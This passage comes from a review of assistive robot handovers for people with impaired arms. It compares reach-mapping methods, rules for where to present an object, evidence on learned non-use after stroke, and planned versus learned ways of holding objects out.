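Semeraro and colleagues explain that a free shoulder brings the hand most of the way to the mug, so the elbow never has to move far enough to reveal its limits. In the two-link arm, offers between 50 and 65 cm from the shoulder only require elbow angles from 44 to 90 degrees. Both a healthy elbow and one with a coefficient of 0.5 can reach all of these angles, so more offers at the same distances would reveal nothing about the limits. The robot would have to hold the mug closer and farther away. The researchers propose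 making offers over a larger region and choosing each point for the information it would give instead of at random.

### Testing places instead of joints

A robot can test places one at a time, without making assumptions about the person's joints. In *A Metric for Characterizing the Arm Nonuse Workspace in Post-stroke Individuals*, Dennler, Cain and colleagues (2023) had a robot arm hold a button at 100 points in front of each of 14 stroke survivors, who had 3.1 seconds to press it each time. A statistical model then estimated the chance of success at the points in between, assuming that neighboring points are about equally hard to reach.

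This works whatever the cause of the difficulty, and the participants had real impairments. But it is slow. One hundred reaches took about 20 minutes and covered only a small region, up to 30 cm from where the hands rested and 40 cm above the table. The map also applies to only one sitting position. A joint model needs fewer trials because, if the model is right, each reach gives evidence about every other place the arm could go.

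The stroke survivors did the whole test twice in each session, once with whichever hand they liked and once with the affected hand only. The experiment was designed to compare the two, because many people use an affected arm less than they could. One participant, who had been right-handed before a stroke affected the right side, used that hand for only 37% of the targets when free to choose, and mostly avoided high points on the right. A robot would need the run with the affected hand only to find out what the arm can do.

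The results also depended on practice. Scores for this gap between ability and use agreed much better between the second and third sessions (a correlation of 0.95) than between the first and second (0.66). Dennler and colleagues therefore recommend a short practice session beforehand. If the same applies to handovers, a robot should give little weight to measurements from its first session with a person.

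Observing someone's daily life instead of testing their reach gives only a loose indication of what they can reach. *Comparison of Reachable Workspace Capacity to Real-World Arm Use Performance* (Cornella-Barba, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) measured the reach of 14 stroke survivors with a depth camera, then tracked their affected arm with a smartwatch for a week. People with a larger reachable space moved the arm in more varied ways (a correlation of 0.66). The correlation with total active movement was 0.47, which was not statistically significant in so small a group.

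The camera measurements could still help a robot that knows only that its user has had a stroke. The affected arm reached less of the upper regions and of the region behind the body than the other arm did, but the two arms did not differ significantly in the lower regions in front. Offering objects low and in front of the person is therefore a reasonable first guess.

### Effort, posture, fatigue and change

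All of these methods map what a person could reach under the test conditions, some of which can change during a single delivery.

After a stroke, the effort of lifting the arm can reduce how far the elbow opens. In an experiment reported in *Neuromodulatory Inputs to Motoneurons Contribute to the Loss of Independent Joint Control* (2018), people with moderate to severe impairment drew the largest circles they could with the affected arm. When they held the arm up with a machine canceling its weight, they covered 69.5% of the area they had covered with the arm on a table. This fell to 56.5% when they had to lift with a quarter of their maximum strength, and to 45.1% with half.

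A person may be able to reach much farther for a mug on a table than for one in midair, even if the joints are the same. The effect may be smaller in people with milder impairments. When Cornella-Barba and colleagues strapped a 500-gram weight to their participants' wrists, it made little difference to how far they could reach. Elastic bands on a healthy arm do not reproduce the link between shoulder and elbow that can shorten a midair reach. This is one reason to be careful with the results of Keyvanian and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Semeraro and colleagues, who all relied on imitated impairments.

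Leaning also changes the map. If Ruth's shoulder is 45 cm above her hips and she leans forward 20 degrees, her shoulder moves about 15 cm closer to the mug. A robot that ignores this will overestimate how far her arm can reach by itself. Semeraro and colleagues avoided the problem by asking the person to keep still, and Dennler and colleagues strapped their participants' shoulders to the chair, but neither method is practical for everyday tasks such as getting a drink.

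*Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation* describes a model with an extra joint for the lower spine, so that a robot can account for leaning separately. When the ten healthy people in its trials had an elbow locked straight and the robot offered an object where an unimpaired person would find it comfortable to take, they compensated by twisting their trunks, leaning back or bending sideways.

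Some people cannot lean far to reach an object. A review of earlier studies, *Trunk kinematics during seated functional activities in individuals with spinal cord injury* (2025), found that people with spinal cord injuries moved their trunks significantly less than uninjured people when reaching forward from a seat. A robot that assumed they could lean 15 cm would leave the mug out of their reach or tempt them to overbalance. The only participant in the physical test by Semeraro and colleagues was standing, so their method has not yet been physically tested with someone in a wheelchair, where armrests may also matter.

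Measuring reach can also tire the person. *Feasibility and effectiveness of a novel dynamic arm support* (2021) reports on six people with spinal muscular atrophy or Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which both weaken the muscles. Their fatigue rose by a median of 2 points (range 1 to 3.4) on a rating scale during a set of arm measurements. For some of them, a session of 25 handovers might reduce the reach that the robot was trying to measure. The particle filter would handle this badly, because it treats the coefficients as constant and combines the first handover with the last as if the person's reach had not changed.

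Over longer periods the changes can be large. Chan and colleagues followed 15 people over 65 with stiff shoulders through two weeks of manual therapy. By the end, they could raise their dominant arm an average of 17 degrees higher in front of them, and they kept the gain a month later. The study had no control group, so practice and chance may account for some of the gain. If Ruth's limit rose from 40 to 57 degrees, her reach at shoulder height would grow from 52 to 62 cm, and a robot using last month's map would still hold her mug too low or too close.

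To keep up, the robot would have to give old evidence less weight and keep collecting new evidence, which it could do during ordinary deliveries. At four mugs of tea a day, it could complete 25 handovers in about a week without tiring anyone. But the most informative offers are near the edge of what Ruth can reach, which is acceptable in a test but irritating when she wants her tea.

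## Where within reach should the object go, and how much effort should be left to the person?

With a map of Ruth's reach, the robot can rule out places where she can't take the mug. Its choice among the remaining places determines how much work her arm does. Most published rules are designed to keep that work low. But stroke clinicians have a reason to preserve some of it, because people who stop using a weak arm may keep neglecting it after it recovers.

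### The usual rules

Ruth and the person with the stiff elbow again each have a 30 cm upper arm and a 40 cm forearm and hand. Ruth can raise her upper arm only 40 degrees forward, while the other person can bend the elbow only 30 degrees from straight, so a rule that suits one of them can fail completely for the other.

The simplest rule is to hold the object at a fixed distance from the person. *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints* (Ardón, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) compares its own method with two such distances from earlier research, 75 cm and 50 cm. A robot that uses a fixed distance treats everyone's arms as about equally long and mobile. If it holds the mug 75 cm in front of Ruth's shoulder, she can't touch it without leaning, because her arm is 70 cm long. If the mug is 50 cm in front of her shoulder and 20 cm below it, she can take it by raising her upper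 arm 21 degrees and bending her elbow 80 degrees. The person with the stiff elbow could not take it there without moving their body.

Another rule starts from a posture that most people find comfortable and puts the object where the hand would then be. Usually the upper arm hangs down and the elbow is at a right angle, which places the mug 40 cm in front of the shoulder and 30 cm below it. This happens to suit Ruth well because her shoulder doesn't have to move, but it doesn't help someone with a stiff elbow. Designers also disagree about which posture to use. Semeraro and colleagues use a reference handover posture with the upper arm parallel to the ground, which Ruth cannot manage.

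A third approach is to minimize torque, the turning force that the muscles at each joint must resist. A 400-gram mug held 40 cm in front of the shoulder adds about 1.6 newton meters (Nm) of torque there, and at 60 cm it adds about 2.4. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ContactHandover*, combine torque with a penalty for bending joints away from the middle of their range:

cost = (1 − α) × torque + α × displacement.

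The torque term is the sum of the squared joint torques. The displacement term is the sum of each joint's squared distance from its middle angle, which is 67.5 degrees for the shoulder and 62.5 degrees for the elbow. The researchers divide each term by its largest value to make them comparable, and α sets their relative weight.

The displacement term is based on a healthy range of joint motion. With both joints at their middle angles, the hand in the two-link arm is 58 cm in front of the shoulder and 14 cm above it. Wang and colleagues allow only points between the waist and the shoulder, so the best permitted point by this term alone is at shoulder height, about 62 cm away. Ruth can reach only 52 cm at that height. Including the torque term would place the mug lower and closer, so whether she could take it depends on α.

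Their evaluation could not have exposed this problem. It used a simulated standing figure 1.7 meters tall and counted part of an object as within reach if that part was less than an arm's length from the shoulder and on the person's side of the gripper.

Some robots use posture scores developed for the workplace. Ergonomists use RULA (Rapid Upper Limb Assessment) and REBA (Rapid Entire Body Assessment) to judge how likely a working posture is to injure muscles and joints. RULA runs from 1 to 7 and REBA from 1 to 15, with higher numbers meaning more risk (Yazdani, Sabbagh Novin and colleagues, 2022, *DULA and DEBA*). These scores are better supported by evidence than most roboticists' formulas. In a literature review, *Systematic Comparison of OWAS, RULA, and REBA Based on a Literature Review*, Kee (2022) found that RULA was the most widely used of the three methods and the one whose risk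 levels were most significantly associated with discomfort and musculoskeletal disorders.

But a score for injury risk at work is poorly suited to planning how a robot delivers Ruth's tea. She takes a mug a few times a day, and her main difficulty is a joint that won't move, which the scores do not take into account. The scores are also coarse. *Ergonomic Optimization in Worker-Robot Bimanual Object Handover* (2024) describes two postures that both scored 4 on REBA, although they differed significantly in comfort and strain. A robot that searches for a better posture by small adjustments gets no guidance when the score stays the same.

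*Ergonomically Intelligent Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes one remedy, which is to replace RULA with the sum of squared departures from a neutral posture at the shoulder, elbow and wrist. That amounts to the neutral-posture rule again. Yazdani and colleagues instead trained neural networks on 6 million postures for each score. The networks agreed with the original scores more than 98% of the time, and their output changes smoothly from one posture to the next, but it takes no more account of Ruth's shoulder than RULA does.

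The remaining rule is that the person's hand should move as little as possible. If Ruth's hand is on the armrest, the robot brings the mug there. This rule assumes that every centimeter of hand movement takes the same effort, no matter which joints move.

### A survey of three distances

Ardón and colleagues built their method around the last rule. The robot makes its choice in three steps, each with its own score.

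1. For the grip, it considers the part of the object the person will need, such as a handle, and chooses the grip farthest from the nearest point where the person might take hold.
2. For safety, it adds up three distances: from the object to the person's hand, from the object to the face, and from the gripper to the hand. More is better, but the score falls to zero if any of them is under 5 cm.
3. For reach, it measures how far the person's hand must travel to the part they will hold. Less is better, and anything over 75 cm is ruled out.

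The safety and reach scores conflict because moving the mug away from Ruth's hand makes it safer but harder to reach. None of the three scores takes her joints into account, so if Ruth and the person with the stiff elbow rested their hands in the same place, the robot would offer both the mug at the same point. In a simulation of the human arm, the average effort was 39 Nm with the object 75 cm away, 20 Nm at 50 cm and 12 Nm near the hand.

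The researchers then asked 259 people which delivery they liked. They recruited nine through a Scottish charity for people with chest, heart and stroke conditions, and 250 through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Each respondent chose which of four animated levels of arm mobility best matched their own. They then watched three clips of about 40 seconds each, one for each method, without being told how the methods differed.

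| Arm mobility | Respondents, inferred from the percentages | Preferred 75 cm | Preferred 50 cm | Preferred near the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 179 | 23.5% | 73.7% | 2.8% |
| High-medium | 26 | 23.1% | 65.4% | 11.5% |
| Low-medium | 14 | 7.1% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| Low | 31 | 3.2% | 16.1% | 80.7% |

Five people with high mobility and 25 with low mobility preferred the near-hand delivery. A robot that followed the majority's preference would hold every object 50 cm away, which would disappoint most people with low mobility, who most need its help.

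The paper's percentages seem to leave out the nine people from the charity, the only respondents whom the researchers sought out because of impaired arms. The paper gives sizes of 27, 18 and 35 for the three impaired groups, but the percentages don't fit them. For example, 80.7% of 35 is 28.2 people. The percentages do fit groups of 26, 14 and 31, which add up to the 71 people the paper elsewhere reports as having some impairment. With the 179 others, that makes 250, the number recruited through Mechanical Turk.

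The rest described their mobility online, and some may have been describing someone else's. One person in the low-mobility group wrote, "I am the primary care taker of my sister," and mentioned how useful the robot could be for her. Also, nobody in the survey took an object from a robot.

The comparison between methods also doesn't isolate distance, because the grip changed too. At 75 cm the robot held the object in an arbitrary way, while in the other two methods its grip allowed for what the person would do next. People may therefore have disliked the 75 cm delivery partly because the object was badly held. Comparing delivery at 50 cm with delivery near the hand gives better evidence about distance.

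Comfort alone does not explain these choices. On average, respondents at every mobility level rated the near-hand delivery the most comfortable, though its lead over 75 cm was statistically significant only in the two groups with the lowest mobility. Yet 97.2% of people with high mobility preferred another option. Ardón and colleagues take this to mean that people who can move freely like to share the work. When respondents ranked what mattered to them, those with higher mobility put safety and comfort first, while those with lower mobility prioritized having the robot move more than they did and receiving the object ready for use.

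The researchers used the survey to train a program that chooses a delivery from the object, the person's next task and their mobility level. It chose correctly 90.8% of the time for objects it had not been trained on. The survey covered only five objects, so the researchers generated 1,398 artificial examples from the preference percentages to cover 27 more. These made up 84% of the 1,657 examples. The accuracy figure therefore measures how well the program recovered a pattern the researchers had built into the data, not how many people would like what the robot did.

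### Why some effort may be worth keeping

People can gradually stop using an impaired limb that could still do some of the work. Research on this effect, called learned non-use, gives a reason not to bring the object all the way to the person's hand, even if most people with low mobility want that.

The idea began with experiments on monkeys, described in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* (Taub, Uswatte and Mark, 2014). After surgeons cut the nerves that carried sensation from one forelimb, the monkeys stopped using it, although the nerves that drove its muscles were intact. Researchers could reverse this many months later by restraining the good forelimb for about a week, or by training the affected one in small steps. The monkeys then used the affected limb clumsily but for many purposes. Evidently, they had learned not to use it even though they could move it.

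*Recovery after brain injury* describes how this might happen in people. Soon after an injury, attempts to use the weak limb fail or take great effort, which discourages further attempts. By the time the limb has recovered a little, the person is used to managing without it. In one study that *Combined Individual Experience and Accelerometry Measurement of Upper Limb Use* cites, 52% of stroke survivors did not use the affected hand for daily activities at home, even though they had shown in the clinic that they could.

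Sporn, Bonyadi and colleagues (2025), in *Use of the non-paretic arm reflects a habitual behaviour in chronic stroke*, tested whether people's choice of arm after a stroke is partly habit. Thirty people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier sat with both arms in a supporting frame. In each trial they reached two centimeters to a target with one arm or the other, and often one target was worth 20 points and the other 10. When they had to hurry, they used the good arm more often in trials where the weak arm would have earned more points. This suggests habit, because carelessness alone would have led to more mistakes with both arms.

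A robot that holds out a mug and waits may create a little of the same pressure. If so, Ruth would use her left hand more often when the robot hands her the mug than when it puts the mug on the table.

After a stroke, many patients also lean to reach something from a chair, although they can use the arm if they have to (Bakhti, Laffont and colleagues, 2018, *Kinect-based assessment of proximal arm non-use after a stroke*). A robot that sees Ruth lean therefore shouldn't conclude that her arm has gone as far as it can. Reaching with the other hand isn't always a sign of non-use either. Dennler and colleagues tested ten right-handed people without a stroke, who used their left hand for about 40% of the space in front of them.

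Non-use matters most if it makes the arm worse. Han, Arbib and Schweighofer (2008), in *Stroke Rehabilitation Reaches a Threshold*, proposed that a person who uses the weak arm often enough enters a virtuous circle, in which use improves performance and better performance encourages use. Below some threshold, use declines instead. Hidaka, Han and colleagues (2012), in *Use It and Improve It or Lose It*, tested the idea on records from a large trial of stroke therapy. In their simplest model, arm function changes every four months according to

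new function = (1 − k) × old function + k × old use,

where function and use both run from 0 to 1 and k is a number fitted to each person. If someone's function is 0.6, their use is 0.3 and k is 0.2, their function four months later is 0.54. Use in turn depends on function along an S-shaped curve, so that a small loss of function can sometimes cause a large drop in use.

This two-way model fit the records better than versions in which use and function did not affect each other. However, over the two years after therapy, use of the weak arm rose in 14 of 48 people in the trial, fell in 12 and did not clearly change in 22.

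A good fit doesn't prove that disuse weakens the arm, because an arm that is getting worse for other reasons also gets used less. The review *Computational neurorehabilitation* calls loss of control through disuse a logical expectation but says that no known research had documented it.

The evidence that people can recover lost use of a weak arm is firmer. Taub and colleagues describe constraint-induced movement therapy, in which patients train the weak arm intensively and usually wear a mitt on the good hand. In one trial, people who had had strokes years earlier increased their use of the weak arm in daily life from 9% to 52% of its level before the stroke in two weeks. They kept about 80% of that gain two years later. Patients who received a placebo treatment did not improve.

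The therapy also includes feedback, home practice, a daily diary and regular problem-solving with the therapist. An early version that only restrained the good arm had a small effect, and Taub and colleagues now regard restraint as the least important part. Holding a mug farther away leaves out these other parts and doesn't restrain the good hand, so we shouldn't conclude that a robot can achieve the same results this way.

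The way the therapists raise the difficulty is more useful to a robot designer. They start with something the patient can do and make it harder in small steps, with frequent encouragement. If people learn to stop using an arm because their attempts fail, placing a mug just out of reach is worse than placing it too close.

The evidence on learned non-use also may not apply to Ruth, because it comes mainly from people with damage to the brain or nerves, and she has a stiff shoulder. Pain or effort could similarly discourage her from using the shoulder, but these studies don't test that.

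### Sparing the joint but using the arm

In *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments*, Lagomarsino and Tassi try to keep effort low while keeping the impaired arm in use. They object to robots that take over the arm's work or bring everything to the hand, because such help could make learned non-use worse. Their robot models the person and itself as one chain of joints, connected at the object, and plans the movement of both.

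The plan must always respect the person's reduced joint limits and the robot's own limits, keep the robot at least 25 cm from the person's pelvis and feet, and clear the armrest of a chair. Within those constraints, the robot's first priority is to bring its gripper and the person's hand together. Its second priority is to keep the impaired joints still and, with less weight, to move the arm forward and back instead of sideways while the robot is still some way off. Neither of these secondary goals may interfere with the first priority.

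The penalty for moving an impaired joint works like the first part of Semeraro and colleagues' cost function, except that it applies to the joint's speed instead of the angle it moves through. Ruth's elbow is unimpaired, so moving it adds no penalty at any speed, and the robot will look for a place she can reach almost entirely by moving her elbow.

Lagomarsino and Tassi present this penalty as a way to counter learned non-use. It does give Ruth a reason to keep using her right arm instead of switching to her left, but her shoulder, the joint most in danger of neglect, gets the least work that the delivery allows.

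The researchers compared their method with two of the usual rules in trials with ten healthy people between 1.58 and 1.93 meters tall. When participants stood with a locked elbow, the researchers compared it with the neutral-posture rule, with the elbow at a right angle. Participants made significantly smaller compensatory movements of the arm and trunk with the new method and moved more smoothly.

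That comparison is an easy test, because the rival rule aimed for a posture that nobody with a locked elbow could adopt. The comparison using seated participants with a blocked wrist is more informative. The rival rule in that test chose the feasible point nearest the hand, much as the reach score of Ardón and colleagues does. It chose a higher point to clear the armrest, and in the example that Lagomarsino and Tassi report in detail, the participant pushed the arm forward and then had to pull it back. Across the group, the nearest-point rule led to significantly greater peak bending at the elbow and shoulder, especially in taller people. The new method also significantly reduced compensation by the unimpaired arm joints.

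In questionnaires, participants reported that the new method let them adopt a more comfortable posture, required less compensation and made them feel safer. They also rated physical demand and effort lower. The other workload ratings also favored the new method, but the differences were not statistically significant.

All of these are gains in comfort. To measure compensation, the researchers squared each joint's deviation from the right-angled reference posture and gave healthier joints more weight, so a low score means the person's good joints stayed near a position the researchers consider comfortable. They did not measure function over time, and the participants were healthy people wearing braces, who had no learned non-use to reverse. The trials support using the method to make a delivery easier for someone with a known restriction, but whether it preserves mobility is untested.

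### How much help people want

The survey by Ardón and colleagues suggests that people with weak arms want the robot to do most of the moving. But research on how disabled people control assistive robots shows that they sometimes prefer the option that takes more effort.

In one study, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm called MANUS for everyday tasks over three weeks. Some steered it themselves, while others let it work automatically. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) and *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) both report that the automatic mode took less effort but its users were less satisfied. One possible reason, according to *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023), is that people with motor impairments may experience an autonomous robot as one more helper to depend on.

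In a study reported in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), people with limited arm mobility rated how much automation they would like, from 0 for none to 10 for a fully autonomous robot. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. The participants agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential, but they valued not being dependent on a device.

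*Cyber Human Interaction* suggests that older people may want to automate tasks they find difficult or dislike, to save themselves for things they enjoy, whereas a person with fewer ways to act independently may get more satisfaction from controlling the robot. In *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024) asked 385 people over 65 in Hong Kong whether they would prefer help from a human or a robot, on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 5 (only a robot). The average was 3.63 for fetching objects, 3.58 for reaching for them and 2.42 for eating. People preferred the robot for tasks like fetching and reaching whether or not they depended on others for daily care.

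Those answers concern who should help, not how much of the reaching the person would like to do. Olatunji, Bily and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 people aged 60 to 79 for *Perspectives of Older Adults on Assistive Robot Support at Home*. The participants were open to help from a robot, but they saw independence partly as being able to do their activities on their own. Someone could want a robot to fetch the mug from the kitchen and still want to reach for it themselves.

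None of this research asked people how far they would like to stretch for an object held by a robot, and steering a robot with a joystick takes a different kind of effort from lifting a stiff arm. Still, the research suggests that people do not always want the least effort, and that ratings of ease do not fully capture what they want.

### Who should decide

A small change in where the robot holds the mug may determine whether Ruth rests or exercises her shoulder. If the robot holds it 40 cm in front of her shoulder and 30 cm below it, her upper arm can hang straight down. If it holds the mug 55 cm in front and 26 cm below, she has to raise her upper arm 30 degrees, which is three quarters of what she can manage. However, she could lean forward 20 degrees and reduce the angle at her shoulder joint to about 20 degrees, so the robot can encourage her to use her shoulder but can't ensure that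 she does.

One reason to put the mug nearer is that Ruth asked for tea, not physiotherapy. The extra reach could hurt her, tire her or make her spill a hot drink, and nobody has shown that it would help her. But small reaches add up, which is the argument for putting the mug farther away. At four mugs a day, the robot would make almost 1,500 deliveries a year, and if it spared her shoulder every time, she would lose a good deal of practice she used to get without thinking.

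At present, the designer usually makes this choice, often without presenting it as one. Setting α in Wang and colleagues' formula, or telling the robot to keep impaired joints still, determines how much Ruth's shoulder will work, but the designer knows the least about her. A therapist can judge which movements are safe and likely to help, and could give the robot a target such as 30 degrees at the shoulder. The robot would then penalize deliveries that required either less or more movement than the target.

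But a therapist's target doesn't entitle the robot to withhold help that Ruth wants. She has to live with the result, and only she knows whether today her shoulder aches or she is late for something. In constraint-induced therapy, patients agree to a written contract about using the weak arm, and the demanding phase lasts for a limited period. A robot could work under a similar agreement. Ruth and her therapist might decide that for the next month the robot will offer light, unbreakable things, such as the television remote, at the farther place in the mornings. It would bring everything else, including the tea, to wherever is easiest for her.

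Without such an agreement, the robot should by default put the remote within easy reach, because the comfort is immediate and Ruth can judge it for herself, while the benefit of a harder reach is still a hypothesis. Even during an exercise, the robot should bring the remote closer if she hasn't managed to take it after a few seconds, or as soon as she asks.

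## Should the way an object is held out be calculated or learned from people's examples?

After working out roughly where Ruth should take the mug, the robot still has to decide which way the handle points, whether the mug is upright and which part the gripper covers. It could use a model of her body to calculate which pose makes the mug easiest to take, or it could copy poses that other people have called good. Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues (2011), in *Human Preferences for Robot-Human Hand-over Configurations*, built both methods and had people compare the results on a real robot. People tended to prefer the learned poses, but had to move more to take objects held out that way.

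### A planner and a learner

Both methods ran on HERB, a research robot with two arms and three-fingered hands. The planner used a jointed model of a person 162 cm tall, who had to be able to take the object by moving only the arm and hand. It used three steps to choose how to hold out the object.

1. For each position and orientation of the object, it counted the ways in which the model person could take it, and it kept the pose with the highest count.
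2. For that pose, it chose the grip and the standing distance that gave the robot the most possible arm postures.
3. Among those arm postures, it chose the one farthest from the limits of the robot's joints.

The count in the first step is a crude measure of ease because it includes awkward ways of taking the object as well as comfortable ones. It also depends on whose arm the model describes. Suppose the model person can take a mug in 40 ways when the handle points left and 25 ways when it points right, so the planner chooses left. If 30 of the ways with the handle to the left and 5 of the ways with it to the right require raising the upper arm more than 40 degrees, Ruth can take the mug in 10 ways when the handle points left and 20 when it points right.

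The learner had no model of the body. Ten people aged 19 to 36 used sliders on a screen to arrange a simulated HERB in front of a simulated right-handed person. They could change the object's position in steps of 10 cm, its orientation in steps of 45 degrees, the robot's distance and its grip. Each of them supplied four good and four bad examples for each of five objects: a plate, a notebook, a bottle, a shaker and a mug. The learner then scored any new configuration by the formula

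score = average similarity to the good examples ÷ average similarity to the bad examples.

The similarity of two configurations is the average of three numbers, one each for the object's pose, the robot's distance and the grip. The first two fall from 1 toward 0 as the poses or distances differ more. The third is 1 if the grips are the same and 0 otherwise.

Because the score divides similarity to the good examples by similarity to the bad ones, a configuration can score higher by being less like the bad examples, even if it is also much less like the good ones. With invented numbers, a configuration with similarities of 0.8 to the good examples and 0.4 to the bad ones scores 2, while one with similarities of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 2.5.

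### What people preferred and how they moved

A second group of ten people, all right-handed and aged 20 to 32, then took the five objects from the real robot. HERB drove up, said "Please take the object" and let go when it detected a pull. It delivered each object twice in a row, once in the planned configuration and once in the learned one, and each person answered four questions about the two deliveries.

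| Question | Chose the learned configuration | p |
|---|---|---|
| Which one did you prefer? | 62% | .09 |
| Which one looked more natural? | 64% | .05 |
| Which one was easier to take? | 54% | .57 |
| Which one was more appropriate? | 62% | .09 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if people had no preference. Only naturalness reached the conventional threshold of .05, and even that result is weaker than it looks because the test treats the 50 answers to each question as independent. The answers came from ten people, and someone who finds one of HERB's arm postures odd may well find the next one odd too.

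The researchers counted how often people in the videos bent forward, stepped forward or stretched an arm out fully, all of which suggest that an object is hard to reach. These movements were less common with the planner.

| Movement | Planned | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Bending forward | 15 | 17 |
| Stepping forward | 2 | 6 |
| Fully extending the arm | 11 | 13 |

The difference in steps matters most for Ruth, who cannot step toward the mug. A healthy person can like a pose that requires a step because stepping takes almost no effort.

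The learner's examples help explain the extra movement. On average, the model person could reach only 66% of the configurations that people had called good, compared with 38% of those they had called bad. For the shaker, 60% of the good ones were out of reach. The people moving the sliders did consider reach, but they were judging by eye, on a screen, what someone else's arm could do.

The model person also poorly represented the people who took the objects, whose average height was 175.5 cm. One recipient, who was 192 cm tall, had to bend for every delivery. A taller person may have been able to reach some of the good examples that the model could not, and much of the bending may have been due to the model's height rather than a fault in either method. A planner that knew each person's measurements might have increased its advantage in reach, though the experiment did not test this.

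The comparison was also narrow because each method produced only one pose per object, so people chose between just five pairs of poses, and the results for individual objects shifted the totals in different directions. Eight of the ten people preferred the learned pose for the mug, but only four preferred the learned pose for the notebook. One woman said that with the planned pose for the notebook she "did not have to stretch [her] hand out as much."

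The planner's clearest mistake was with the mug. HERB held it out upside down, with the handle toward the person, and some people twisted their hands to turn it upright as they took it. The planned handover of the mug led to five of the awkward movements, compared with one for the learned handover. The planner had found a comfortable grip on the handle, but its formula didn't account for people drinking from mugs. A designer could easily add that missing rule, so the mistake isn't a flaw in calculation itself, but the learner picked the rule up from people's examples without anyone having to write it.

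### The right way up

The same rule helps with objects other than mugs. Cakmak and colleagues also showed 61 pairs of pictures to the people who had supplied the examples and asked which configuration they preferred in each pair. In 19 of the pairs, only one picture showed the object in its everyday orientation, such as a bottle standing up or a notebook lying so that the person could read it. They chose that orientation 84% of the time. A robot that knows how an object usually sits can apply this preference even if it has no examples for that object.

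Other preferences from the pictures would transfer badly. People chose the higher position over the lower one 86% of the time, perhaps because it made the object easier to see, but a higher position is worse for Ruth. The preference may not hold even for healthy people once they take real objects. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), 30 people adjusted a real robot's handovers to suit themselves. They settled on different values, and most of them moved the object down from where it started.

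Even "everyday orientation" needs interpreting. The researchers defined the mug's everyday orientation as upright with the handle on the right, but if Ruth is taking it with her left hand, the handle should be on the left. If the mug is full of tea, it must stay upright, so the robot should rule out every other orientation before it considers anyone's preferences.

### Gripping for the next use

People who hand things over adapt their grip to what the receiver will do next. Cini, Ortenzi and colleagues (2019), in *On the choice of grasp type and location*, recorded 5,202 grasps by 17 pairs of healthy people. One member of each pair first did two tasks alone with each of 17 objects, then passed the objects to the partner, who did the same tasks. One task was always to put the object on a box, and the other was specific to the object.

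The results are clearest for the two objects with handles. When the receiver only had to put the object on the box, givers held the key by its handle in 84.3% of handovers and the screwdriver in 60.8%. When the receiver needed the handle for a task, those figures fell to 5.9% and 21.6%. Givers therefore left the handle free when the receiver had a use for it, not as a general rule.

People also covered less of the object when handing it over. The researchers defined a power grasp as one that involved the palm or the base of the fingers, and a precision grasp as one that used only the outer parts of the fingers. For the object-specific tasks, people used power grasps 42.2% of the time when they were going to use the object themselves and 18.9% when they were passing it on. The receivers then gripped the object much as the givers had when working alone.

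Participants could not use both hands or shift the object within one hand. Most healthy people can do both at home, so they can quickly turn around a badly presented screwdriver. Someone with one usable hand and stiff fingers may be unable to do so. Although the restriction makes the experiment less realistic for most people, it makes it more realistic for many users of assistive robots.

The receiver must also be able to see the part they need. In *Robot, Pass Me the Tool* (2022), Ortenzi, Filipovica and colleagues had 17 healthy people reach for a hammer, a screwdriver and a pair of scissors that a robot held out in virtual reality. The researchers sorted the poses into four levels by how much of the handle was visible. When more of the handle showed, people started sooner, reached faster and grasped the handle more often. For the hammer, each step up in visibility added about 13 points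 out of 100 to people's ratings of how easily they could use the tool immediately. The researchers suggest keeping at least 80% as much of the handle visible as in a pose that shows it clearly.

That advice can conflict with pointing the handle at the person, because a long handle looks short when it points at their eyes. Participants in the experiment also never felt the tool's weight, since each trial ended when the virtual hand touched it. For someone who has trouble turning their wrist, a comfortable handle angle may matter more than a full view of the handle.

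### Newer systems learn the grip and calculate the place

More recent systems mostly combine calculation and learning. They learn from data which part of the object a person will want, and calculate or fix in advance where to hold it.

ContactHandover, whose formula for the transfer point combines torque with joint angles, learns the grip from contact maps. A contact map marks the parts of an object's surface that someone touched while using it. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on maps of 27 household objects, with 50 people's maps for each. The network takes in the object's shape and predicts where a person would touch it. The robot then scores each possible grip by

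score = 0.5 × confidence that the grip will hold − 0.5 × share of the predicted contact points that it blocks.

A grip with 0.9 confidence that blocks 60% of the points scores 0.15. A grip with 0.6 confidence that blocks only 10% scores 0.25, so the robot uses that one. Finally, the robot turns the object so that the contact points are as close as possible to the person's eyes.

In simulation, the system succeeded in 68.5% of handovers, compared with 51.1% when the orientation was random and 63.0% when the robot ignored the contact map in choosing its grip. A handover counted as a success if at least half of the places people actually touched were visible and at least half were reachable. Ignoring the contact map lowered success less partly because the most stable grips often leave the useful part free anyway, as when a robot picks up a mug by its rim. But the system uses only the object's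 shape, so it cannot distinguish a full mug from an empty one and may tip Ruth's tea toward her face.

*Intent-Handover* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2025) also uses the person's words. The person can name an object or say what they want to do, such as cut paper. A model that handles both language and images identifies which object they mean and which part they will hold. Another model predicts the shape and position of the receiving hand. The robot rules out any grip aimed at the part the person needs, then prefers one that approaches from the opposite side to the hand and stays well away from it.

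Thirty people aged 22 to 35 tried the full system and three versions with features removed. On a seven-point scale, they rated the full system 5.8 for competence, against 5.0 when it ignored the part they would hold. They rated its safety 6.1, against 4.7 when it ignored the position of the hand. Comfort ratings hardly changed unless the researchers removed both features, probably because people adjusted their hands to compensate for a poor presentation. People with stiff wrists might not be able to adjust, so these ratings may understate how much the grip matters to them. The full system chose the right object and part in 132 of 150 trials and completed the delivery in 110.

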